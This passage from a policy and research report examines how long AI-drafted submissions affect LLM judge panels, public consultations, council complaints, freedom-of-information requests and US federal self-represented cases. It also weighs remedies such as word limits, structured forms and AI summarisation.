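The statistical selection gave the best coverage with all four models, although GPT-4o improved by only about three percentage points. It also reduced the differences in coverage between articles at the beginning, middle and end of the material. Padmakumar and colleagues report that the improvement did not come from longer summaries.

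The analysis compares articles by position rather than by length, but the method should give padding little advantage. If a 2,000-word comment makes the same point ten times, the extracted versions of that point will be very similar, and the method will tend to keep one. But a long comment with 20 different points still supplies 20 candidates, while a short comment may supply only one. This may be fair if the points are useful, but AI makes it easy to generate many different weak points.

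The method also does not take into account how many people made a point. If five hundred people each say that a road will be dangerous, it handles the repetition much as it handles padding by one person. It is therefore better suited to finding out which issues people raised than to measuring support for them. An organisation that needs both could record how many people made each point before discarding the repetitions.

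### Votes on short statements

Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, describe how participants on Polis, an online platform used in Taiwan and elsewhere, write short statements and vote anonymously on whether they support statements by others. Participants can vote without writing anything, and writing a long explanation does not give them extra votes.

This removes the direct effect of word count, but participants can still gain influence by writing more statements or by wording them well. Few people will vote on every statement in a large consultation, so the order in which the platform shows the statements could also matter. Short statements also leave little room for evidence. Someone who knows about a flood channel can state that it exists, but other participants may not know whether to believe it. Lazar and Manuali do not report a comparison between Polis and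 a summary of ordinary written comments, which is needed to measure the advantages and disadvantages of each procedure.

Some projects combine votes with a language model. One used Polis to gather priorities for AI policy, then had a model summarise and group the arguments. Unless the summary includes the vote totals, readers can't see how much support each statement received, and what the model includes can override the votes.

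In another approach, called generative social choice, GPT-4 writes new statements intended to represent groups of participants. Each group deserves statements in proportion to its size. With five statements for 100 people, for example, a group of 20 with similar views should get one. Lazar and Manuali cite a test on abortion policy in which 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

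That is a promising result, but the figure does not show whether people who wrote little were as satisfied as those who wrote a lot. GPT-4 uses what participants write to predict which new statements they would support. It may predict less accurately for someone who wrote only a sentence, even though the procedure gives everyone the same weight. Comparing the satisfaction of brief and detailed writers would be a simple check.

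### Debates and panels of LLM judges

Organisations can also combine the verdicts of several models. The earlier calculations showed that a majority vote can strengthen a bias that the models share. Experiments have found a similar effect when models discuss their verdicts before deciding.

*Judging with Many Minds* (2025) compared two ways of combining LLM judges. In one, models debate, criticising one another's judgments before settling on a verdict. In the other, a meta-judge reads several models' judgments and makes the final decision. Debate amplified bias in every combination of judge and critic, including those with stronger models. A meta-judge's verdicts were about as consistent as a single judge's, but generally less consistent when it had only two judgments to read.

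A possible reason is that debating models no longer make their mistakes independently. If one argues that a longer answer is more thorough, the others may adopt the argument. A meta-judge also reads the other models' arguments, but it does not send its own view back to them for another round. The paper measures consistency. As with the tests of reasoning models, a drop in consistency does not by itself show that the verdicts moved towards longer texts.

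A panel's bias also depends on its members. On padded pairs, some of the five judges that Soumik tested favored the longer text and others the shorter, with an average score of +0.18. Choosing one of them at random for each pair would therefore give a smaller bias than always using Llama, but a larger one than always using GPT-4o. Without the 16 failed expansions, the reconstructed scores average about −0.13, a slight preference for the shorter text.

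To test a majority vote, someone would have to count the models' verdicts pair by pair in Soumik's data. An organisation choosing a panel would need to do the same with its own kind of documents, since length biases that cancel out across a group of models on chatbot answers may not cancel out on complaints or planning objections.

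## Public comments, complaints and court filings drafted with AI

Officials in several countries say that people now send them far longer letters, applications and objections than a few years ago, and they mostly attribute the change to chatbots. Most of what they say about length is either an estimate of a general pattern or an anecdote about a single case. The best measurements, from US federal courts, are counts of cases and the entries in their records rather than pages.

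### Surges in government services

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) collects 84 possible cases from 11 jurisdictions. It defines agentic flooding as a surge in the number or complexity of requests, caused by AI agents, that substantially strains a government service. It counts ordinary chatbots as agents, and almost all the cases involve nothing more advanced. In 87% of the cases, language models helped people produce legally sophisticated text cheaply.

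To find the cases, the researchers had Google's Gemini models search the web for candidate services in 12 countries, across 13 areas such as benefits, taxes, courts and public participation. They kept a service only if AI could plausibly make requests easier to produce, there was evidence that demand had changed, and officials or a reputable outside source had publicly attributed the change to AI. Fewer than 4% of the 2,288 candidates passed. Officials made the attribution in 58 of the 84 cases, and only outside sources did in the other 26.

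One of the researchers reviewed the model's recommendations and followed them for 98% of the 2,210 services that the models investigated. This is weak evidence that the final list is accurate, because the model recommended removing the service in 95% of cases, and the 28 disagreements could all be among the hundred or so services it recommended keeping or investigating further.

#### How many cases concern length

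Schmitz and colleagues coded 50 cases as involving more requests and 76 as involving more complex requests. These groups share 42 cases, so 34 involved more complex requests but not more of them, and eight involved more requests but not more complex ones.

The researchers did not code length separately. Complexity includes longer letters, but also the AI-generated medical certificates that some people in Brazil used to claim disability benefit, and a certificate can be false without being long. The 76 cases are therefore an upper limit on the number that involve longer submissions, and the true figure could be much lower. Length is certainly an issue in the German social courts, where some letters ran to more than 4,000 pages. The published dataset describes each case in words, so anyone could count the cases in which an official mentions length.

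Even that count would probably exaggerate how often AI lengthens submissions. Officials can recognise AI-written text by reading it, but a short online form that AI filled in may look like any other. Schmitz and colleagues acknowledge that this makes free-text cases more likely to enter their dataset. A long letter full of case law also attracts more attention than a short one, whoever wrote it.

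Schmitz and colleagues argue that any explanation other than AI would have to account for many officials making the same mistake independently. Their argument is fair given that the 84 cases span different countries and services, but the officials are not fully independent, because they read the same news and discuss the problem with colleagues. Only 25 of the cases have figures for demand over time, and in some of those, demand began rising before ChatGPT's release in 2022. Schmitz and colleagues make no claim about how much of any surge AI caused.

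They describe the strain so far as modest compared with that from earlier mass comment campaigns. In the more serious cases, such as lawsuits and objections to property valuations, a successful submission is worth money or obliges officials to act, and the difficulty of writing one used to limit the number of submissions.

#### Mass and forged submissions

Long submissions, mass campaigns and forgeries are different problems, although AI makes all three easier to produce. Organised campaigns in the United States have submitted challenges to voter registrations in bulk, which can overwhelm an election office even if each challenge fits on one page. The Brazilian certificates are harmful because their content is false, and shorter ones would do just as much harm.

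Schmitz and colleagues list consultations on Japan's energy plan, English local plans and German environmental assessments as cases where submissions became both more numerous and more complex. When 1,000 people send the same ten-page objection, an official who spots the duplication can read it once and record 1,000 supporters. But if a chatbot words each objection differently, the official has to read much more to find out whether they make the same points.

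### Complaints and letters to officials

According to Media Drum World, Deborah Evans told the Guardian in late 2026 that a complaint to a council once ran to about two pages and that most are now around ten times as long. Evans heads Lawyers in Local Government, which represents 5,600 British council lawyers. By her estimate, and assuming 400 words a page and the reading speed used earlier, an official now needs over half an hour to read most complaints, up from about three minutes.

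ERR News' *Courts, local government being inundated with sometimes comedic AI-generated submissions* gathers similar accounts from officials in Estonia, and The Irish Times' *Problem at work?* (2025) quotes one woman on correspondence about employment disputes. In Britain, Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner publishes guidance for public bodies* reports on advice from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which oversees freedom of information requests.

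| Process | What the speaker or organisation reported | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Complaints to UK councils | Typical length has grown from about two pages to about 20 | Estimate |
| Complaints to UK councils | One complaint had about 200 pages | Anecdote |
| UK information requests | Some requests are "very long, repetitive" | Estimate without a figure |
| Estonian courts | Applications of 50 or 60 pages are not uncommon | Estimate |
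| Letters to the Estonian municipality of Rae | Residents' letters have become longer | Estimate without a figure |
| Irish employment disputes | Correspondence is much longer, and some cases bring dozens of items | Estimate and anecdote |

The reports all describe a change in the same direction, but they are not six separate measurements of it, because none of the speakers gives a sample, a period or a method of counting.

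Some details also changed as outlets repeated them. TechRadar's *'Everyone's got a free lawyer'* attributes the phrase "very long, repetitive" to Evans, speaking about complaints, but Local Government Lawyer quotes the same words from the ICO's guidance on information requests. Media Drum World used AI tools to compile its article from the Guardian and other reports. The same claim in several outlets may therefore come from one interview.

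#### What the tenfold estimate could mean

Evans's members probably see an unrepresentative selection of complaints, since a short note about a missed bin collection is unlikely to reach a lawyer. Her estimate may be right for the complaints that council lawyers handle but too high for complaints overall.

"Most" is also a strong claim. Hollie Wickens, who handles constituents' problems for a Labour MP, told the Guardian that half of the emails her office receives involve AI. If councils receive a similar share, AI could hardly have made most complaints ten times longer. But the share may be higher for councils, and Wickens's figure is an estimate.

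The estimate may describe the average length better than the length of a typical complaint. Suppose that 91 complaints have two pages each and nine have 200. The average is then almost 20 pages, although 91 of the complaints are as short as before. The council has about as much to read as if everyone had written 20 pages, but nine people wrote 91% of it. Page counts from a single council would help show whether most complaints have become longer or only a few have.

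#### Recognising AI by its length

Media Drum World reports that councils recognise chatbot text by its length, bullet points and certain stock phrases. In Rae, the municipality's head mentions unusual dashes, headings and the formatting of references. An official who uses length as one of the signs will find that AI-written complaints are long, because short ones are taken for human writing. Some long letters written without AI will also be classed as AI-written.

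This problem affects claims about AI-written complaints but not claims about complaints in general. A council could compare the average length of all its complaints in 2021 and 2026 without knowing which ones AI had written. The comparison would show whether complaints had become longer, but not why.

#### Counts of complaints and requests

Several bodies publish reliable counts of submissions. The Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *News from the Ombudsman* reports 27,625 complaints in 2025–26, a third more than the year before and the steepest increase in a decade. Media Drum World cites government figures showing that individuals made 28% more new employment tribunal claims between April and June than a year earlier. Transport for London received 4,769 information requests in 2025–26, a record, but only 5% above the previous peak.

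Rosenbaum's *Generative complaints* charts complaint numbers for a wider group of British ombudsmen and regulators. All these figures measure how many people complain, not how long their complaints are, and they could rise for many reasons besides AI, such as a housing shortage or a change in benefits.

The amount officials have to read is the number of complaints multiplied by their average length. If complaints rose by a third and their average length doubled, officials would have about 2.7 times as many pages to read. Without figures for length, nobody can tell how large the real increase is.

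foimonkey, in *Generative AI and FOI*, shows where such figures might come from. The author trained a small language model to detect AI text and ran it on more than a million information requests that people had made through WhatDoTheyKnow, a public website. The training set contained about 38,000 requests from before chatbots existed and about 13,000 that the author had generated, mostly with GPT-4o.

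The requests are public, so a researcher could use the same archive to chart their length year by year. Comparing the length of the requests that the detector flags with that of the rest would be less reliable. If the AI-generated requests in the training set were longer than the human ones, the detector may have learned to treat length as a sign of AI, as councils do. The comparison would then make AI requests look longer even if many of them were short.

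### A wind-farm plan in Estonia

The clearest account of long submissions disrupting a public decision comes from the municipality of Põhja-Pärnumaa. It suddenly began to receive extremely long submissions while working on wind-farm planning applications, and they held up the whole process. Madis Koit, the head of the municipality, told ERR News that it must respond to people's opinions before it can proceed, and that answering "hundreds and hundreds" of AI-generated questions takes so long that "other matters simply grind to a halt".

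This is an anecdote from one side of a dispute. Koit does not say how many people sent the questions, how long the delay lasted or how many of the questions were reasonable. Residents who oppose a wind farm may have good reason to ask about noise, birds and property values, and a municipality that wants to finish its plan may find even fair questions a nuisance.

His account does explain why word counts can underestimate the work. An official can skim padding, but one with a legal duty to respond has to deal with each separate question. A page that lists 20 questions could take a day to answer, while a ten-page letter that makes one point might take an hour. AI makes it easier to produce questions as well as words.

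Checking sources adds to officials' work. Gerli Lehe, the head of Rae, says AI-written letters sometimes contain passages of law that do not match the real text, so her officials check them line by line. Estonia's prosecutor general, Astrid Asi, says people add references and justifications because it is so easy. Looking up a false citation can take an official much longer than reading it, and estimates based only on reading speed leave out that time.

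Professionals, as well as untrained members of the public, submit long AI-drafted texts. In a criminal appeal in Tartu, a state-appointed defence lawyer cited Supreme Court rulings that did not exist or had a different meaning. The court concluded that AI had generated the text and cut the lawyer's fee by as much as two thirds. The case concerns accuracy rather than length.

### Self-represented plaintiffs in US federal courts

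Court records provide much better data. In *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, Shah and Levy (2026) analysed more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases from fiscal years 2005 to 2026, excluding those brought by prisoners, to find out whether AI had changed how many people go to court without a lawyer and how much work those cases create.

| Measure | Before AI tools spread | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
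| Share of cases with a self-represented party | About 11% | 16.8% (fiscal 2025) |
| Self-represented cases per year | 23,210 | 41,490 (fiscal 2025) |
| Docket entries per self-represented case, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 (second quarter of 2025) |
| Complaints that a detector flagged for AI text | 1 of 800 | 18% (early 2026) |

The share had stayed near 11% for about two decades. It later rose because cases brought by self-represented plaintiffs nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167. The number of cases in which only the defendant was self-represented fell slightly. The rise was mostly in civil rights, consumer credit and foreclosure cases, where much of the work is writing a clear account of events. There was almost no change in patent and securities cases, which need sustained expertise.

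All but six states had more self-represented cases in 2025 than in any year before AI tools spread. A writing tool that became available everywhere could produce that pattern more easily than a local policy could. But because everyone gained access at about the same time, Shah and Levy have no comparison group without AI. They say the data are hard to explain unless AI played a role, but they do not claim to have estimated its effect.

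#### Entries, cases and pages

A docket is the court's running record of a case. Each entry records an event, such as a motion, a response, an order or the scheduling of a hearing. Shah and Levy counted the entries in the first 180 days after filing. They used only cases filed at least 180 days before their data ended, because more recent cases would have had less time to accumulate entries.

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more early entries per court than before AI tools spread. Entries per case had risen by 38%, so the number of cases per court must have risen by about 87% (2.58 / 1.38 ≈ 1.87). In proportional terms, about two thirds of the growth came from additional cases and one third from more activity within each case.

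Neither figure measures document length. A two-page motion and a 200-page motion each add one entry, so the count would not change if people filed the same number of motions but made each a hundred times longer. It could also rise because people were filing many short motions. More entries give a court more events to deal with, but they are not evidence that texts have become longer.

Schmitz and colleagues say the study found a dramatic increase in both the share and the "average length" of self-represented cases. The claim about length is misleading, because Shah and Levy found that these cases take about as long to finish as before, and the 38% increase was in the number of entries. Readers might also take "length" to mean pages, which the study did not measure.

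Shah and Levy ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints from 2019 to 2026, and the share it flagged rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Counting the words in these complaints would show whether they became longer over time. It would also show whether the flagged complaints were longer than others of the same type, provided that the detector did not itself rely on length.

### Did short submissions receive less attention?

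Neither the officials nor the researchers compared how an organisation treated short and long submissions in the same process. Their accounts give reasons to expect crowding out, but nobody has measured it. People can ask AI to write a short submission, so sorting by length would not separate submissions drafted with AI from those written without it.

Crowding out would also work differently in a complaints office that has to answer everyone. It would delay replies, whereas the official in the consultation described earlier ran out of time and left some comments unread. For example, a hypothetical office might have 35 working hours a week and receive 60 complaints a week that take half an hour each. That work takes 30 hours, so there is no backlog. If ten of the complaints take two hours each instead, the total rises to 45 hours and the backlog grows by ten hours every week. After a month,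 a new complaint that still takes half an hour would wait more than a week longer than before.

Some officials say AI-drafted submissions are causing delays. In The MJ, a local-government magazine, a body that handles complaints and information requests says AI content often makes them needlessly complex, which affects "how quickly we can look at people's concerns". Which? reports a similar warning about complaints against banks in *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*. Koit's remark about other matters grinding to a halt describes a wider effect, in which long submissions about one plan delay unrelated work. These are officials' accounts, and none gives waiting times for short submissions before and after people began drafting with AI.

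Vonnie Sandlan, who runs a British MP's office, says that her team no longer replies to the automated emails people send through campaign websites, so that it can concentrate on individual constituents' cases. The office stopped replying to these emails because they were automated, not because they were short. It was under pressure at the time, but Sandlan does not say how much of that pressure came from long AI-written letters.

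The US court data come closest to testing whether self-represented cases take judges' time from other cases. If they did, cases with lawyers should take longer to finish, but Shah and Levy found that the share of cases finished within 90, 180 or 365 days has so far hardly changed for either group.

This evidence is useful but limited. The sharp rise in docket activity began only in 2025, and few of the affected cases had been running for long when the data ended. Judges may also have kept to the usual timetable by spending less time on each case, which would not show up in case durations. Finally, the comparison is between people with and without lawyers, and either group could file long or short documents.

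A complaints office could use its own records to test whether long complaints crowd out short ones. It would need each complaint's length, the dates it was received and answered, and its outcome. If short complaints waited longer in teams that had received many long ones, and the teams were otherwise similar, that would be direct evidence that long complaints delay short ones. To find out whether officials also considered short complaints less carefully, the office could have independent reviewers check a sample of the decisions without knowing how busy each team had been.

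### Longer submissions and access

The same surges can look very different to applicants. Schmitz and colleagues list the burdens of dealing with government, including finding out what one is entitled to, understanding the rules, filling in forms and putting up with repeated unpleasant contact. AI can reduce all of them. These burdens deter poor people and those with little digital experience more than others, so the smaller number of letters sent before AI did not fairly represent the people who had something to say.

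Sandlan, whose team is working beyond its contracted hours, accepts that AI could help people who struggle to put their problems into words. A person with a good case and poor written English might once have sent two confused paragraphs or nothing. If a chatbot turns the case into four clear pages, the letter is longer because it contains information the official needs. Under the definitions used here, an official who takes the longer letter more seriously shows a length preference but no verbosity bias.

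Shah and Levy looked at how self-represented cases ended and found little sign that the quality of the cases had changed. Outcomes should have worsened if AI had mainly brought in worthless claims, so the finding suggests that the additional plaintiffs have cases about as good as those of earlier self-represented plaintiffs, who already did worse in court than people with lawyers.

AI could also have improved the writing in plaintiffs' filings while bringing in weaker cases, so that the two effects cancelled out. For example, self-represented plaintiffs might have won ten of 100 cases before AI. If they now bring 180 cases, AI drafting might help the original 100 plaintiffs win 12, while the 80 new plaintiffs, with weaker cases, win six. The success rate would still be 10%. The outcome data also cover only cases that ended within the observation period, so they omit the longest disputes among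 the recent cases.

People now challenge refusals more often in the German social courts because doing so has become easy, but Schmitz and colleagues note that there is no evidence of a higher chance of success. This weighs against the idea that judges reward longer or more polished claims, although a change in the mix of cases could hide an advantage. There is no comparable evidence for public consultations, which often have no win or loss to count.

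AI can help people make complaints and requests, but a long AI-written letter may serve its sender worse than a plain request would. Jim Moore, a British employment adviser, says many of his clients receive bloated AI-written letters that inflate minor incidents and often fail to say what the writer wants. The ICO's *Freedom of information (FOI) and artificial intelligence* suggests that public bodies ask people to make sure an AI-drafted request reflects what they need to know. The consumer group Which? tells people who use a chatbot to draft a complaint to check the draft for length as well as accuracy and tone.

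mySociety's *Responding to AI-driven demand on public systems* (2026) argues that lowering the barrier to access need not overwhelm the people who respond. mySociety runs WhatDoTheyKnow, where each request and its answer are public, so that others can find the information without asking again. FixMyStreet, its site for reporting problems such as potholes, aims to reduce duplicate reports in a similar way. This could reduce the number of separate submissions on a common problem, but someone with an individual dispute over care or benefits still has to describe it to an official.

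## Limits and forms meant to protect short contributions

Public bodies have mostly responded to longer submissions with advice, and only occasionally with firm limits. Governments had responded explicitly in 56% of the 84 cases that Schmitz and colleagues collected, usually with something narrow or non-binding, such as guidance on using AI. They had made it harder to submit in 14 cases, redesigned part of the service in 13 and introduced AI tools of their own in 21. Schmitz and colleagues think some of these responses appear effective, but they did not measure the success of any. Nobody else seems to have measured it either, so the case for each remedy depends on reasoning about how it should work.

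### Requests for shorter complaints

Ombudsmen, who investigate complaints about public services or firms, often ask people to write less. According to Manitoba Ombudsman's *Using AI Tools For Your Complaints*, people do not need to write a very long complaint or refer to any law. Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) advises agencies that it does not matter whether someone used AI, as long as staff can understand the problem. It advises staff who cannot understand the problem to phone or write to the person and ask for an explanation in the person's own words.

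The Alberta Ombudsman warns that it may require people to rewrite long AI-written complaints, because sifting through them takes time away from investigating. OCO's *AI use for complaints*, from the Irish ombudsman for children, contains a similar warning, as does the advice of Mid Cheshire Hospitals NHS Foundation Trust in England. Someone who used a chatbot because they find writing difficult may give up when asked to rewrite. A phone call avoids this problem but takes more of an official's time.

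Some bodies instead help people to use AI better. Ombudsman Western Australia offers a prompt that asks a chatbot for a simple, clear complaint in the person's own voice, including the outcome they want. The example prompt in Dover District Council's *Using artificial intelligence (AI) to help write your complaint* asks for a reasonable length and no repetition. A prompt costs almost nothing to publish, and people can still get help from AI. But it only works if they find it before they write, and it may not persuade someone who believes longer complaints are stronger.

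### Manchester's complaints policy

Manchester City Council's *Customer Complaints Policy* (2025) requires complainants to ensure that any AI-generated content is "relevant, accurate and as short as possible". If officials feel that the use of AI is making a complaint harder to understand, the council may "decide which information you have submitted is included for investigation".

The rule sets no word limit, so a complicated complaint can be as long as it needs to be. It could also save an investigator from answering 20 pages of irrelevant law. But the council chooses which parts of a complaint against itself to investigate. An official could leave out a paragraph that looks like padding but contains a date crucial to the complaint. The policy commits the council to clear explanations in general, but the passage on AI does not specifically require it to tell complainants what it has left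 out. They can ask the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman to review the case after the council has finished with it.

Officials also have to decide whether AI wrote the text. If they treat length as a sign of AI, as some councils do, they may apply the rule to a long complaint that someone wrote unaided.

When the council decides whether someone's contact has become unreasonably persistent, which can lead to restrictions, it takes into account that some people find it difficult to be concise. The policy's passage on AI includes no such allowance, although people can ask for help with complaining as a reasonable adjustment, or complain by phone.

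### The Information Commissioner's guidance

The ICO published its guidance on AI-drafted information requests on 6 May 2026. Practitioners had reported that requests were becoming more numerous and more complex (ICO, *New guidance to support public authorities dealing with AI-generated FOI requests*, 2026).

The ICO's guidance does not limit the length of information requests. A request drafted with AI is valid if it meets the ordinary legal requirements, even if it misquotes the law. When the wording is unclear, the authority should ask what the person wants. The ICO also offers text for authorities' websites, which says that short, straightforward requests usually get quicker and more accurate answers. The Northern Ireland Policing Board's *Using AI to help draft information requests* (2026) uses this text.

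When an authority asks a requester for clarification, the 20 working days it has to respond start again, according to mySociety's *New ICO guidance* (2026). If the authority asks on day 15 and the person replies at once, the answer could arrive on day 35 without being late. A clear request avoids this delay, so people have a reason to follow the advice.

Authorities can refuse a request if answering it would cost more than a legal limit, though they must then help the person to narrow it. They can also refuse vexatious requests, which can include those that place an excessive burden on the authority, repeat earlier ones or aim only to disrupt its work. Local Government Lawyer's *Researchers warn of "agentic flooding" of public services with AI generated communications* points out that legislators did not have machine-written requests in mind. The cost limit would give little protection against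 a request's length, because a ten-page request for one easily found document would be cheap to answer once someone had worked out what it was asking for.

### What a word limit changes

A firm length limit is easier to apply than a judgment about relevance. In *Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, the law firm CMS suggests that organisations consider "reasonable word limits" or structured formats. It is unclear how many have adopted them. *British institutions report influx of AI-generated complaints*, a UA.News summary of the Guardian's reporting, mentions ombudsmen introducing limits on complaints and attachments but does not name the ombudsmen. TechRadar describes word limits as something organisations are still considering.

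The consultation in the earlier example had 900 comments of 100 words and 100 comments of 2,000 words. A limit of 300 words would cut the long comments from 200,000 words in total to 30,000. All the comments together would then come to 120,000 words, and the long ones' share would fall from 69% to 25%. The table compares this with other limits, again assuming the official reads 240 words a minute.

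| Limit per comment | Long writers' share of all words | Time to read everything | Share of the long comments removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 20.1 hours | 0% |
| 1,000 words | 53% | 13.2 hours | 50% |
| 500 words | 36% | 9.7 hours | 75% |
| 300 words | 25% | 8.3 hours | 85% |
| 100 words | 10% | 6.9 hours | 95% |

The official has ten hours, so a 300-word limit ensures that every short comment is read, but a 540-word limit would be just enough. The stricter limit cuts another 24,000 words from the long comments, which the official would have had time to read in the remaining hour and 40 minutes.

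Even with the 300-word limit, the longer comments are three times as long as the others, so a reader who takes length as a sign of effort could still favour them. If the official records one position per person, the limit does not change how much anyone's position counts.

A word limit can also cut evidence along with padding. Under a 300-word limit, someone with a valid complaint about three years of care involving five departments would have 60 words for each department, while someone whose long comment had only 100 words of substance would lose nothing. An office could allow longer complaints on request, though this adds a step for people with complicated cases. It could instead ask for a 300-word summary with the evidence attached, which works only if officials open the attachments when they need them.

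People can also respond to a limit in ways that defeat it. Someone with 2,000 words to submit could split them into seven comments, unless the organisation checks identities and accepts only one comment per person. Others may write up to the limit because it is there. If all 1,000 participants used a chatbot to write the full 300 words, the official would receive 300,000 words, slightly more than with no limit. Each person would have an equal share of the text, but the official would again have time to read only about half of it.

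A word limit would also do little to help officials who must answer every question, as in the Estonian wind-farm case, because a chatbot can fit 20 questions into 300 words.

#### Limits in court

Courts limited the length of documents long before chatbots existed. Rule 32 of the US Federal Rules of Appellate Procedure normally limits the main brief in an appeal to 30 pages or 13,000 words, though judges can allow more. The limit is generous, and most people who write these briefs are lawyers. The brief also does not have to contain all the evidence, because an appeal starts from an existing court record.

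Rule 8 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the complaint that opens a federal civil case to contain "a short and plain statement of the claim" but sets no word limit. This leaves room for a complicated claim, but a person without a lawyer has to work out what a judge will consider short. A fixed limit would be clearer, but it could force a plaintiff to leave out a fact needed to establish the claim.

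### Structured forms

A form can shorten submissions by limiting them to what the official needs. In its *Policy on the Use of AI tools to prepare material for correspondence*, Ireland's Office of the Ombudsman asks people to answer the specific questions on its webform in their own words. The office reports that longer AI-drafted documents often lack the necessary information, and that these cases generally take longer. It bases this on its own experience and gives no figures.

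A form may help short contributions more than a word limit does. With questions about the date, the place and the desired outcome, it shows someone who would have written two vague sentences what to include. Three short answers can then be as useful as a four-page letter. Officials can also find the same information in the same place each time, so they are less likely to overlook a short answer because another answer is long.

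A form with set questions may leave people nowhere to put something its author did not think of. A consultation form on a new road might ask about traffic, noise and cost. The one resident who knows about the flood channel would have to put it under the wrong heading or leave it out. An open question at the end would solve this, but it would also let people submit a long essay written by a chatbot, so it would probably need its own length limit.

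In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Royal Borough of Kingston upon Thames (25 027 475)* (2026), a woman in London complained that the council now accepted new complaints only through an online form, and that the form's word limit and text boxes were too small for her complaint. The Ombudsman declined to investigate because doing so was unlikely to achieve anything worthwhile, so the decision does not establish that the form gave her enough room.

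A form that adapts to the answers might handle unusual cases better. The *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Statement* from EWOSA, an energy and water ombudsman in South Australia, describes an online complaint form that uses AI to generate follow-up questions and suggest improvements where something is unclear. The questions could help someone who writes a two-sentence complaint add the missing details. But the suggestions could also steer people towards the kinds of complaint the form handles best, so the office would need to compare the final versions with what people first wrote.

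### Why a cap on requests does little about length

Governments can limit how many requests each person makes, or charge for each one. Schmitz and colleagues note that such limits are unlikely to help when requests become longer. In the consultation example, each of the 1,000 people sent one comment, so with a cap of one comment per person, the long writers would still supply 69% of the words. A cap could even make requests longer, because people who could send only one letter might put three questions in it.

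Fees can also fail to discourage length. Someone bringing a court claim in England normally pays between £35 and £10,000, depending on the amount claimed, according to National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints*. That may discourage some claims, but the fee doesn't depend on whether the claim is two pages long or 200. A charge per page would discourage length directly, but people with complicated problems would have to pay more.

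Sometimes, though, the number of submissions is the main problem. RadicalxChange's *Building the Canals Before the Flood* describes a dispute in Sydney over a car park used by a go-kart track. The track's supporters, with help from AI, sent the council 3,682 submissions, with 345,000 words in total. The previous record for a development application was 800 submissions. The average submission had about 94 words, so a 300-word limit might have made little difference. The track's operator said the submissions would take staff 45 days to read. At 240 words a minute, one person could read them in about 24 hours, so the estimate is too high unless it includes other work, such as recording and answering each submission.

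### Official summaries of long letters

Officials can also use AI to deal with long letters. UA.News reports that some councils are considering using it to summarise letters and draft first replies. LocalGov's *Complaints* reports that Wiltshire Council is exploring AI tools after a sharp rise in complaints. About 40 schools already use an AI-assisted platform to log, sort and manage complaints, according to Local Government Lawyer.

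A one-page summary takes less than two minutes to read, while a 20-page letter takes over half an hour. But checking the summary requires reading the letter, which uses up the time saved. An office that wants to save time therefore has to leave most summaries unchecked.

Checking a sample of summaries can miss a serious problem. Suppose the model leaves out the decisive fact when summarizing one letter in 50. An official who checks 50 randomly chosen summaries has a 36% chance of finding no such error. Yet an office that receives 5,000 long letters a year would overlook the decisive fact in about 100 of them.

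A complaints office could send each model-generated summary to the letter's writer and ask for corrections before deciding anything. Many people would find this easier than rewriting the whole letter, and they know best what the model has left out. It would add some delay, and a writer who trusts the model too much might approve a bad summary.

If officials read short submissions in full and summarise only the long ones, errors in the summaries affect the people who wrote at length. Summarising all the submissions together puts short ones at risk too, because the summary has limited space and may leave them out.

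The same applies when AI sorts complaints instead of summarising them. In *Embracing AI's transformational impact on consumer complaints*, Harris (2026) warns that rigid automated systems at financial firms could filter out complex cases or miss signs that a customer is vulnerable. Harris is the chief operating officer of the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service, which uses AI to support its investigators but leaves the decisions to people.

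### Proposals for services and consultations

For services such as benefits, the more ambitious proposals would reduce the need to write at all. *When AI floods government services* (2026), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, recommends structured online services, digital identity and standard data formats. An authority that already knows someone's income and address can fill in that part of the form itself. In some cases it could pay a benefit automatically, without an application. Schmitz helped to develop the article, so its agreement with the paper by Schmitz and colleagues is not independent support.

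These changes could make services easier to use and reduce how much officials have to read. But they require investment and often new laws, and large projects can take years. They are also less suited to complaints and objections, where the authority needs information it does not already have.

RadicalxChange, which campaigns for new democratic methods, proposes consultation tools that identify positions supported by people who otherwise disagree. Ten thousand letters making the same point would count as one view held by one group. A view would gain weight when more groups share it, however many words or letters each group sends. RadicalxChange wants five to ten members of the US Congress to try this with their constituents' letters, and would measure the staff time saved and the accuracy of the results.

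This would remove most of the advantage of sending more text. As with key-point selection, the office would still need a separate count of how many people held each view. RadicalxChange says the method keeps minority views from being drowned out. It may help them appear in the results, but a view held by only one group would still gain little weight, as would a true fact known to a single resident until others had heard of it and agreed.

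The method would also encourage campaigns to use AI to invent people who disagree about everything except the point the campaign wants to promote, instead of sending many copies of one letter. RadicalxChange proposes checking where submissions come from, but strict identity checks could discourage some genuine participants.

### Who bears the cost

AI can help people with limited English or poor literacy, and Harris says it can make a significant difference for some people with neurodevelopmental conditions. The NSW Ombudsman in Australia has published research on an AI complaint portal for people who speak English as a second language. These people may find it hardest to start again in their own words when asked to.

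A chatbot can cut a complaint to 300 words in seconds, so people who use one well can easily meet a word limit, while those who write without AI have to do the cutting themselves. A limit introduced because of AI-written complaints could therefore put more pressure on people to use AI.

Professional representatives have less excuse for excessive length than people who complain for themselves, because they charge for their work and should be able to edit it. Harris reports that some have used AI to send more than 200 pages in response to a six-page provisional decision. An ombudsman could set a strict limit for representatives and allow individuals more room. This would shorten some of the longest submissions without making it harder for individuals to complain.

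*Consumers won’t have to declare use of AI, rules Ombudsman*, an article in the property-industry publication The Negotiator, reports that Lesley Horton of the UK's Property Ombudsman rejects making complainants declare whether they used AI. She argues that legitimate complaints should not face unnecessary barriers. A declaration would not make a complaint shorter, and it could discourage people who fear that officials would take them less seriously.

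An office that introduces a limit or form may also find it hard to measure the harm this does. If people give up, complaint numbers and waiting times both fall, so the change looks like a success. The office could learn more by counting how many people start the online form without finishing it, and by asking advice centres whether their clients have stopped trying to complain.
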